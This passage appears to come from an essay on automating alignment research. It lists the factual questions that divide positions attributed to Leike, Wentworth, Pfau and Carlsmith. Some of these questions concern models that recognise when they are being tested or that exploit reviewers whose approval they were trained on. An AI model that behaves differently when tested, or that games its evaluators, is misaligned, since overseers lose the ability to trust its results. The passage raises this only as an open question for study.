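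More expert ratings would not solve this problem, because the experts cannot see the outcome either. Better containment would let researchers observe more outcomes safely, but the more a test differs from real use, the easier it may be for a model to recognise.

### Questions that divide the positions

Much of the disagreement comes down to factual questions:

- When a critic points out a real flaw in an alignment argument, how often can people who had missed it confirm that it is a flaw? Leike's original case needs the answer to be "usually". Wentworth expects it to depend on how well they already understand alignment.
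- How much less reliable do reviewers become when a model has trained on their approval?
- How many of the fuzzy decisions in automated research affect its conclusions? Leike's plan can tolerate poor judgement if it affects only a few, while Pfau sees a risk of subtle errors throughout the work.
- Do different AI models make the same mistakes on fuzzy tasks, and do people share them?
- Can developers build an AI system that does alignment research as well as the best human experts without first making conceptual advances that nobody can test? Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that they can.
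- Do skill and honesty on checkable tasks carry over to conceptual ones, and can researchers find this out before they have to rely on it?
- How much can safe tests reveal about what a model would do when it has a real chance to cause harm?
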